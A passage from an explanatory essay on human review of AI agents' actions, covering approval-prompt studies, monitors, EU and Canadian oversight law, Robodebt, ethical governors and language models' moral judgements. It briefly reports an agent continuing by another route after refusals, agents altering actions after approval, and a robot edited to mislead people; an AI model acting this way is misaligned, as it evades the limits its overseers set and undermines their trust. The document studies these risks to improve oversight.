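The last version opened with the user's own restriction and ended by stating plainly what the action would do, for example that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". Reviewers could open the events behind each statement. This version did not call the action a violation, so reviewers still had to decide whether it was one.

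Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from reorganising it may be due to chance. After adjustment, reorganising was estimated to reduce harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 whether they saw the log or the summary. Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and recruited unpaid volunteers through social media.

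In this design, the summary of effects relies on a monitor outside the agent that records which files the agent built from which sources. When tested separately, the monitor detected 89 percent of violations, and the reviewer wouldn't see any that it missed. For the supplier, the reviewer's screen might read "This order disconnects 12 Mill Lane. The second notice is known only from an email." That would help the reviewer spot the forged notice, but the screen would also have to show the call notes for the reviewer to learn about the dialysis machine.

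Yan tested a different remedy, letting people set rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did.

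The reason is that participants avoided deciding by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the questions came back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under the rules, participants approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically. Some of those approvals may have been sincere, since people can welcome an action they didn't request. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that people will use the control a system gives them.

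Research outside the study of agents supports making people think before they see the machine's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs of this kind, including one that asked people to make their own decision before an AI showed its suggestion. As a group, the designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with explaining its suggestions. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which may explain why products rarely include them.

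### Reviewing plans and showing effects

People may look harder at some requests than others. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39 percent of Claude Code's plans but only 3 percent of its permission prompts. A plan is written in ordinary language, comes before any work is done and covers the whole task, so users have more to disagree with.

But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another way of writing the program, and nobody has measured how many dangerous plans people catch. Agents can also depart from a plan after someone approves it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, which is a form of automation bias. Reviewing plans might be a good use of people's attention, but only if a gate also stops the agent from departing from the plan.

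Zhong and colleagues propose that reviewers look at what a command did after it has run but before its changes become permanent. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes, as Tether and Caper do, but it lets the user decide whether to keep them, based on a list of the files created, altered or deleted. Reading a sensitive file can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the file is read and names it.

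The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on eleven tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it judged the changes to be normal and left them for the user to review. In one of these, a release script had deleted the folder containing the program's source code. The researchers say the user could correct all three cases, which is true, but they did not test whether users would. On 112 routine tasks, the average number of interruptions per task fell from 0.9 with ordinary Claude Code to 0.4 with YoloFS.

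*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to approve an agent's actions, proposes that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. Reviewers could then focus on the few requests where a mistake would be permanent. One practitioner described refusing several requests and then seeing the agent continue by another route, with no way to tell whether it still respected the limit. A prompt that reports an action's effects would at least make such a detour visible.

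### Remedies that are still proposals

An agent can also change an action after a reviewer has approved it. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an order for machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the delivery address. The scan still proves that the right person approved the original order, but nobody has approved the new one.

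In an opinion piece, a consultant proposes that each approval should cover only the transaction shown on the screen. The approval would lapse if the transaction changed in any important way, or after a time limit of, say, five minutes. He cites no experiment, but part of the idea doesn't need one, because ordinary software can compare the order it is about to execute with the one on the screen. If an electricity supplier's employee approves a disconnection on Monday and the household pays its bill on Tuesday, the expired approval prevents the AI agent from cutting the power on Wednesday. These checks don't improve the employee's judgment when approving the disconnection.

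Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. A reviewer who misses several could take a break, move to other work or get more training. Similarly, airports have long inserted images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of baggage.

Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test of this kind, so planted errors can clearly be used to measure a reviewer's performance, but it is less certain that they improve it. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed nearly twice the share of silent defects after seeing their results from the first three tasks, but practice could also explain that. A visible failure seemed to sharpen their attention only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group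 included just six people, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds up, planted errors would have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert.

The supplier would also need to make sure that approving a planted disconnection could never cut anyone off. The records would show how attentive each employee was. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews.

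They also propose that nobody should review an action if they benefit from its approval. At present, the person who approves a coding agent's commands is usually the person waiting for it to finish. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent. At the supplier, an employee with a weekly target for clearing overdue accounts has a reason not to open the call notes. Someone from the team that looks after vulnerable customers would not have that incentive, and would probably understand why a dialysis machine matters. However, separating the roles takes time, and a reviewer who is further from the task may understand it less well.

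Mitchell and colleagues also propose breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They suggest combining these measures, since no single one is likely to be enough, but this is a position paper and they did not test the combination.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

European law already requires human review of some automated decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence,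 training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules.

The supplier's agent may not be covered. The list includes AI that is a safety component in the supply of electricity and AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness, but an agent that enforces an existing debt does not clearly fit either category.

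The article also requires oversight to be effective without setting a maximum miss rate or specifying how to measure effectiveness. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues told the programmers in their study that the automatic checks were incomplete, and most silent defects still got through. When AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately. That rule is stronger, but two very weak reviewers would still miss most dangerous actions. If each caught 13.6 percent of them, and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 25 percent.

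Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

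In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed an apparent loophole in the word "solely", which was that a company could have an employee click "approve" at the end. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left with neither company having to answer for an automated decision.

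The ruling concerned a score passed from one company to another, but the same reasoning would probably count against a supplier whose employee approves nearly every disconnection an agent proposes. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities also suggests this, because it requires human involvement to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. An approval rate of 97 percent, which Anthropic reports for permission prompts in Claude Code, would not be enough to show that the review was a token gesture, since most of the requests may have been fine. A regulator would also want to know what the reviewer saw and how long they took.

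### Do these duties protect anyone?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks such duties can do harm. In a 2022 paper, he compared 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people mostly can't provide that oversight. The policies then give a false sense of security, because an agency can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the person who reviews its output. When something goes wrong, that person is also the easiest to blame, although others chose the system and decided how much time each review would get.

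Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it. Under this approach, the supplier would have to test its employees on past accounts, including some whose notes mention a medical need, before relying on them to approve disconnections.

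Mitchell and colleagues suggest that weak review could also make later reviews harder. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent is working well and use them in training. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, this training could produce agents that write confident, oversimplified requests. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

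The experiments described here mostly support Green's claim about reviewers' ability, but a reviewer who is bad at spotting errors can still be useful. An organisation that has to name the person who approved an action can't so easily blame the computer. If the reviewer can reverse decisions, the people affected also have someone to appeal to. The reviewer then doesn't have to search hundreds of cases for the bad one, because the people appealing have already found it and know things that aren't in any record.

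The argument from accountability depends on the reviewer's working conditions. It would be unfair to hold an employee responsible for a disconnection if they had 15 seconds to review it, no call notes on the screen and a target to meet. Whoever designed the job would be responsible, which is close to Green's view.

The argument from appeal seems stronger, and Green's evidence about inattentive reviewers has little bearing on it. But an appeal protects a dialysis patient only if it comes before the power goes off. The household learns from the supplier's second notice that time is running out and whom to call, so if the supplier never sent it, the household may also lose its chance to appeal.

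## What does ethical review establish, and how much of it can a machine do?

When a household appeals against a disconnection, the supplier has to justify cutting off its electricity. Ethical review requires that justification before anyone is harmed. Before the supplier starts using the agent, reviewers can assess the whole system, including whom it could hurt and whether it should be allowed to disconnect anyone. Once the agent is running, each disconnection it proposes can be checked before it takes effect. People can do the first kind of review because it happens only a few times and can take weeks. An agent that proposes hundreds of disconnections a day would need a much faster check, so researchers have tried to automate it.

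### Scoring a system before anyone uses it

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make decisions about the people and businesses they serve. According to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the requirement also covers systems that only assist an officer who makes the final decision.

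The assessment is a questionnaire. As the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. They cover matters such as the effect on people's health and whether anyone could reverse the decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department is doing to reduce the risks. If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, then:

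score = R if M < 0.8 × 77, and score = 0.85 × R otherwise

The score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system on one of four levels. Under the directive's 2023 text, the levels have these consequences:

| Level | Score | Final decision | Expert reviewers | Approval needed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | System may decide | None | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | System may decide | At least one | Nobody |
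| III | 51–75% | A person must decide | At least one | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A person must decide | At least two | Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) |

The department answers the questions at the design stage and again before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system it built. At Levels III and IV, a senior official or a group of ministers can refuse to let the system run. At the lower levels, the procedure mainly requires the department to think about the risks, consult its lawyers and publish its answers.

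Some of the scoring seems questionable. A system with 98 risk points scores 58 percent, so a person must make each final decision. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 49 percent, and the system may decide alone. Many of those points are for consultation, data quality and privacy, which are worthwhile but don't replace a person looking at the individual case.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, where a low score counts against the department, but for the risk questions it means that an unknown risk is scored as a low one. The directive doesn't bind the electricity supplier, but if the supplier filled in the form without knowing how many of its customers depend on medical equipment at home, the agent would look less dangerous as a result.

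The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping the requirement for a human decision at Levels III and IV, and asking departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrule the system. These records would help correct a form filled in before the system had affected anyone.

Departments were slow to publish assessments. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22, more than four years after compliance became compulsory. In November 2025, the government's first AI register listed more than 400 systems. Many of them probably make no decisions about individuals and so need no assessment, but the published assessments cover only a small part of the government's use of AI.

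### The European assessment

The EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from some users of high-risk AI. The duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27*, an online copy of the provision as adopted in 2024, lists what the assessment must describe:

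- how the organisation will use the system
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harms those groups might suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organisation sends its results to the national authority that enforces the act. It does not have to wait for approval, so the assessment can't stop a system unless the organisation changes its mind or the authority uses its other powers. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), this duty applies from 2 December 2027, as do the human-oversight duties for the same systems.

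Even if the supplier's agent were classed as high-risk for being a safety component in the supply of electricity, Article 27 would not apply to it, because the article excludes critical infrastructure.

If the supplier did the assessment anyway, much would depend on which affected groups it listed, since the article covers only harms to those groups. If it listed "customers in arrears", it would probably describe cold rooms and spoiled food, but if it listed "people who rely on medical equipment at home", it would have to say what happens to them when the power goes off and what it will do about it.

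### A panel that controls funding

Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review, which can withhold funding. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who helped design it, describe it in *Ethics and society review* (2021). University ethics boards normally protect the people who take part in a study, so they may give little scrutiny to a study that has no participants but could lead to a harmful product. Stanford's review covers harm to people other than the participants.

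Researchers who apply for a grant write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and to particular groups, with a plan to reduce each risk. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the money until they have completed the process.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, research that gave affected people no role, possible misuse, and data that represented some groups poorly. In a later survey, 58 percent of the researchers felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

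These results show that researchers will accept such a review and that many think it changes what they do, but not that the changes prevented any harm. The researchers were also reporting on a process that controlled their funding. The paper reports no project that lost its funding, so we can't tell what the panel would do with a proposal it thought nobody should carry out.

Company ethics boards usually have less power. In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8–4 against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. The vote was not binding, and the company announced that it was developing the drones anyway. Axon paused the project only when the disagreement became public, with nine board members resigning.

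### How Robodebt survived its warnings

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, reviewers reached the right answer but had no power to stop the system. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used a simple formula, with no machine learning, to find people who might have been overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

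Australians on benefits reported their income every two weeks, and their payment depended on what they had earned in those two weeks. The tax office usually held only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. When the figures seemed not to match, the scheme asked the person to explain. If they didn't, or couldn't, it could spread the total evenly over the period:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

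Suppose a student claims benefits for half the year and correctly reports earning nothing in that time. In the other half, the student stops claiming and earns 26,000 dollars. The formula spreads this income evenly over every fortnight of the year, including those on benefits, at 1,000 dollars each, so it produces a debt that the student does not owe.

A competent review could have found the main faults by asking a few questions:

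- Does the law allow the government to claim a debt on the basis of an average?
- For whom will the average be wrong? (Anyone whose income varied, which includes many people who need benefits for part of a year.)
- What does the system conclude when someone does not reply? (Some letters went to old addresses, so silence did not mean agreement.)
- Can the person realistically correct the mistake? (Some had to find payslips from years earlier.)

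In late 2014, before the scheme began, a lawyer in the department responsible for social security policy advised officials that debts based on averaging would not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later said that the scheme would save a large amount of money and needed no change in the law.

Later warnings came from outside the department. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal the rulings, which were unpublished and applied only to the individual cases, so the scheme continued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but the commission found that officials misled the Ombudsman about the earlier legal advice. In 2018, a law firm wrote draft advice that cast serious doubt on the method, but the department never asked for a final version.

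The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised against the method. Shortly afterwards, it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

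A questionnaire like Canada's would have included a question about legal authority, but a department willing to ignore its own lawyers could also have given a reassuring answer to it. Publication might have helped more, because an outside accountant or welfare lawyer could have spotted the fault in the formula. The commission recommended that the government make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that it consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems.

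For the supplier, this means someone outside the debt-collection team should see the agent's rules before launch, and someone should be able to suspend the agent when complaints suggest the rules are wrong. Reviewers would still judge only the rules in general, not the account with the dialysis machine, which might not exist until a year later.

### The ethical governor

A check on each action needs a way to turn ethics into a calculation. One of the oldest designs for such a check came from military robotics. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), by Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, describes a component that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. They named it after the governor on a steam engine, which limits the engine's speed.

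The governor turns sensor readings into logical statements, such as "the target is in a cemetery". It then applies prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and obligations drawn from the orders for the mission. The robot may fire only under this condition:

permit(a) ⇔ no prohibition forbids a ∧ at least one obligation requires a

The second half means that the robot needs a positive reason to fire, not just an absence of objections. If the action passes, the governor compares weapons and firing positions to find a combination whose expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the importance of the target. If it finds none, it refuses.

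Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one test, based on a reported incident in Afghanistan, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters were legitimate targets, but the governor withheld permission because the cemetery was a protected place.

The governor is technically a runtime monitor. Only the source of its rules makes it an ethical check, and a pass means that the action broke none of the written prohibitions. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that robots could not reliably distinguish a civilian from a fighter, in which case the governor would apply its rules correctly to false information. Arkin's general answer was that robots need not be perfect, only better than soldiers, who are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful.

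In the disconnection case, the supplier might prohibit disconnecting any household with a medical flag, and its arrears policy would give the positive reason to disconnect. If the account had no flag, the governor would permit the order, as the supplier's written rule does.

### Ranking the principles

A governor that only prohibits actions has difficulty when every option breaks a rule. For example, an aircraft running out of fuel has to land even if every place it can reach is forbidden. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for such situations. People rank ethical principles for the agent, and it picks the plan whose violations are least serious under that ranking.

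The method also needs rules that say when an action counts as breaking a principle. For the supplier, one of these could be:

disconnect ∧ medical_risk ⇒ breaks "do not endanger health"

Suppose the supplier ranks three principles, with the most important first:

1. Do not endanger anyone's health.
2. Treat customers who owe money alike.
3. Collect debts on time.

In a simplified version of the method, the agent compares the most serious principle that each plan breaks. If two plans tie, it looks at the next most serious. It has three plans for the household, and the table shows which principles each would break:

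| Plan | Medical risk not entered | Medical risk entered |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect today | None | 1 |
| Hold the order until someone has phoned | 3 | 3 |
| Write off the debt | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| **Agent's choice** | **Disconnect today** | **Hold the order** |

The household's situation is the same in both columns. The only difference is that in one column, a person or program has converted the remark in the call notes into the entry "medical_risk = true".

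Dennis and colleagues used a model checker, a program that works through every combination of beliefs the agent could have, to prove that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Because the proof is relative to those beliefs, it holds in both columns. It would also hold if the supplier moved "collect debts on time" to the top of the list. The agent would then disconnect the dialysis patient even if the risk had been entered, and a proof would show that it had made the most ethical choice under the supplier's ranking.

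Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield (2018) demonstrated a related danger in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. Their robot helped a person win a simple guessing game by predicting the result of each possible action and choosing the one best for the person. Changing one line of code made it compete with the person or mislead them. A ranking is just as easy to edit, so whoever can change it needs at least as much supervision as the agent.

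The ranking also leaves out probability, so health outranks payment whether the danger is nearly certain or extremely unlikely. The supplier still has to compare the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm when it decides how much evidence is enough to enter "medical_risk", even though the ranking appears to settle that comparison.

The method does put the disagreement in writing. A patients' charity could read the three principles and the rule above them, and object to the order or to the definition. With most company procedures, it would have to infer the priorities from how the company treats people.

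### Asking a model for a moral verdict

A language model can assess whether the disconnection is acceptable from the call notes, the account and the proposed order, without a list of principles. The best-known early attempt was Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. They trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements from American crowd workers and other sources. When crowd workers rated Delphi's answers to new questions, they agreed with about 92 percent.

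The public soon found that adding a pleasant phrase could reverse Delphi's output. It labeled genocide wrong, for example, but labeled it acceptable when a user added that it would make everybody happy. Zeerak Talat and colleagues (2022) made a more basic criticism, that such a system presents a survey of some people's opinions as what everyone ought to do. The 92 percent figure measures agreement with crowd workers, and it might have been different with another group.

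Newer models' verdicts are much better informed and better explained, but the wording of a question can still change them. In the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and 285 people in the United States. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But they were also more likely to favour doing nothing when acting would break a moral rule but produce a better overall result.

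The second study, with 474 people, varied the question so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant leaving things as they were. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they could reverse their advice when only the wording had changed. People did not show this tendency. The third study found the same biases in everyday conflicts taken from an internet forum. The fourth compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and the results suggested that this training was the likely source of the biases.

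In the supplier's case, a model with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should we disconnect this household?" and to "Should we leave this household connected?" An employee who asked only the first question would think the model was cautious. A preference for inaction would protect the patient from disconnection, but it would do harm if the question were whether to send an engineer to restore the power.

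A model's moral ratings can also change too little when the meaning of a scenario changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) altered a few words in short moral scenarios so that the act became much better or worse. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him. People's ratings shifted considerably, but the models' ratings changed much less, so models that had closely matched human ratings on the original scenarios did much worse on the altered ones. The models may have been responding to the scenarios' overall resemblance to familiar ones.

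These two findings suggest a test the supplier could run on any model it considers. The supplier would take past accounts and write two variants of each. The first would reword the account without changing its meaning, so the model's verdict should stay the same. The second would change one fact that matters, such as replacing "dialysis machine" with "washing machine", so the verdict should change. A model that fails on the first variant is responding to irrelevant details, and a model that fails on the second is missing relevant ones. The supplier can run this test without deciding in advance which moral theory is correct.

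Models also disagree with one another. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen asked seven models to assign blame in more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit (*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, 2025). Each model was fairly consistent when asked again, but agreement between models was low, and their verdicts differed substantially from those of Reddit users. So the supplier's choice of vendor could determine the verdict on some households, and running the same model twice would not reveal this.

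Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and current models may well be steadier. Even if they are, it would still be unclear how to interpret a good score. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), distinguishes giving acceptable answers from giving them for relevant moral reasons. A model may have learned what people usually write about a type of case. That can work well until a case differs from the usual ones in an important way, for example when a routine disconnection would affect a house with a dialysis machine.

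Agreeable answers can also hide the difference. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's ethics column in the *New York Times*. The study measured readers' impressions of the advice. An employee who reads a well-written moral justification for a disconnection may be less likely to open the call notes.

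### Is a consistent check worth having?

A sceptic could conclude that these methods leave out ethics. A completed impact assessment shows that an organisation followed a procedure. A verified ranking shows that a choice fits the ranking, and a model's score shows that its verdicts resemble some group's. None of this shows that the ranking or the group is right. In 2014, a panel of officials who cared mainly about savings could have followed every step of the procedure and approved Robodebt.

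But people who make such decisions without a method often make them arbitrarily. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared decisions on asylum claims in the United States. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Differences between their cases are unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the supplier's employees differ even a tenth as much, a household's safety depends partly on who is working that day. A ranking would at least apply the same priorities to everyone, and the supplier could correct a bad priority once for all its customers.

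But consistency is only worth having if somebody corrects the mistakes. Robodebt applied its formula consistently, so one error reached hundreds of thousands of people. If each official had used their own method, only some would have made that mistake. A consistent check therefore makes complaints more important, because one valid complaint may reveal a fault in thousands of other decisions.

The argument for naming the people affected seems stronger, because it doesn't depend on the check reaching the right verdict. Article 27 requires a list of them for a whole system, and Stanford's panel asks for one too. A language model could write one for each action. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar ability on the 1,000 moral scenarios in *MoReBench*. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about the scenarios, including which considerations an answer should identify.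 Models' results on mathematics and programming tests did not predict their results on *MoReBench*, so the supplier can't assume that the strongest general model would write the best list.

An employee can check an entry on such a list more easily than a verdict. To check a verdict that a disconnection is "acceptable", the employee has to redo the whole judgement. If the list includes "someone at this address may use a dialysis machine (call note, 12 April)", the employee can read the note and phone the house. The model might still miss the remark, or list so many remote possibilities that nobody reads them. But a wrong entry leads to only one unnecessary phone call, so the supplier could make the call compulsory whenever the list includes a possible medical need, and hold the order until someone has answered.

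## Why does judging context resist automation?

The compulsory phone call protects a household only if someone or something recognises that a remark in the notes points to a medical need. People often say that nobody can automate this step because it depends on context, meaning facts about a case that the written rule doesn't mention. They may mean any of three things:

- nobody can write down in advance all the context that might matter
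- a machine can't judge context
- a machine shouldn't be the one to judge it, even if it could

The right response for the supplier depends on why judging context resists automation. If the only difficulty is writing everything down, a language model that reads the notes may solve it. If machines judge badly, the supplier needs people or better machines. If a machine shouldn't make the decision, improving the machine won't help.

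### Rules that run out

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart thought every general rule has both clear and doubtful cases, and in *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature "open texture".

H. L. A. Hart gave two reasons why rules can't settle every case in advance. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they miss. In his example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, whoever wrote the rule preferred quiet to traffic but never had to choose between quiet and a child's toy car. A longer definition of "vehicle" wouldn't help until somebody made that choice.

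Lon Fuller replied the same year with a harder case. Some veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet it seems odd to say the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that people need to know what a rule is for even when its words are clear.

The disconnection is more like Fuller's truck than Hart's toy car. The supplier's rule is clear, since the flag is either set or not, and here it isn't. But the rule's answer is probably wrong. A gate that escalates only when a term is unclear would therefore let this order through.

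Agents make it harder to write complete rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a phone app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's task can change while the agent is working, so the policy may have to change too.

Lawmakers have long had the alternative of leaving some of a law's content open. In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, whose content is settled before people act, from standards, whose content is settled afterwards by whoever decides the case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives a speed limit of 45 miles per hour as an example of a rule. The law on spills in grocery stores is a standard, because it requires stores to take reasonable care without specifying how many minutes they have to clean up.

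Kaplow argued that a rule costs more to write, because someone has to work out the answers in advance, while a standard costs more each time someone applies it. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, and standards suit rare or varied ones. The supplier could keep its rule about notices and dates, and add a standard against disconnections that would endanger someone. Until recently, applying that standard meant paying an employee to read every account. A language model can do this cheaply, provided it applies the standard well.

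So it is true that nobody can write down all the relevant context, but that only rules out a gate made entirely of rules.

### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view called particularism. He argues that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If you lend me a book, that is normally a reason for me to return it to you. But if I learn that you stole it from the library, the fact that you lent it to me is no longer a reason to return it to you.

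The same can happen with the dialysis machine. A patient's connection to it is normally a strong reason not to cut the power. But if a wiring fault has made the machine's casing live, that connection becomes a reason to cut the power at once. A checker that always treats medical equipment as a reason against disconnection would get this case wrong, and so would a fixed ranking of moral principles if its rules treated every disconnection of a patient as a danger to health.

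Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), accept that reasons can behave like this but deny that it rules out principles. A principle can include the conditions under which a fact counts. For example, a patient's dependence on a machine might count against cutting the power unless the supply itself endangers the patient. Dancy can keep adding exceptions, but McKeever and Ridge think the list must end somewhere, because otherwise it would be hard to explain how anyone knows what to do in a new case.

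Brad Hooker's more practical objection, from 2000, is that people need to be able to predict what others will do. It is risky to make an agreement with someone who may later decide that this particular promise doesn't count. The supplier's customers likewise need to know what will get them cut off.

This dispute matters less to someone designing a gate than it might seem. No supplier has a complete set of principles, even if one exists, so both sides should expect exceptions to the gate's rules. They disagree about whether adding each exception to the rules brings the supplier closer to a complete list. The supplier could get some evidence by counting the new kinds of exception its staff find each year. If the number falls steadily, adding them to the rules is worthwhile, although the rarest exceptions may also be the most dangerous.

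### What makes a fact relevant?

A standard tells a checker what to look for, such as danger to a person, but not which of the many facts about an account bear on it. AI researchers first met a version of this difficulty in logic. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem. If a program represents the world as a set of logical statements, it needs to be told what each action changes and also what it leaves alone. To conclude that a household still has the same address after the supplier sends it a letter, the program needs a statement such as

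address(h, s) = x ⇒ address(h, result(send_letter, s)) = x

Here s is the situation before the letter is sent, and result(send_letter, s) is the situation after. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, a program could need almost 50,000 such statements. Logicians have since solved most of this problem by having programs treat a fact as unchanged unless an action is known to change it.

In 1984, the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the same name for a broader problem, which he illustrated with three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this but doesn't realise that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that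 moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore when its bomb goes off.

Suppose the household's call notes contain forty remarks, including ones about a dog, a lost parcel, the hold music and a dialysis machine. To see that the dialysis machine matters, a checker has to connect several facts missing from the supplier's database: dialysis machines run on household electricity, patients need them several times a week, and missing treatment can kill. It also has to ignore the dog without first proving it irrelevant. A keyword list that catches "dialysis" would miss a remark like "Dad's on his machine most nights".

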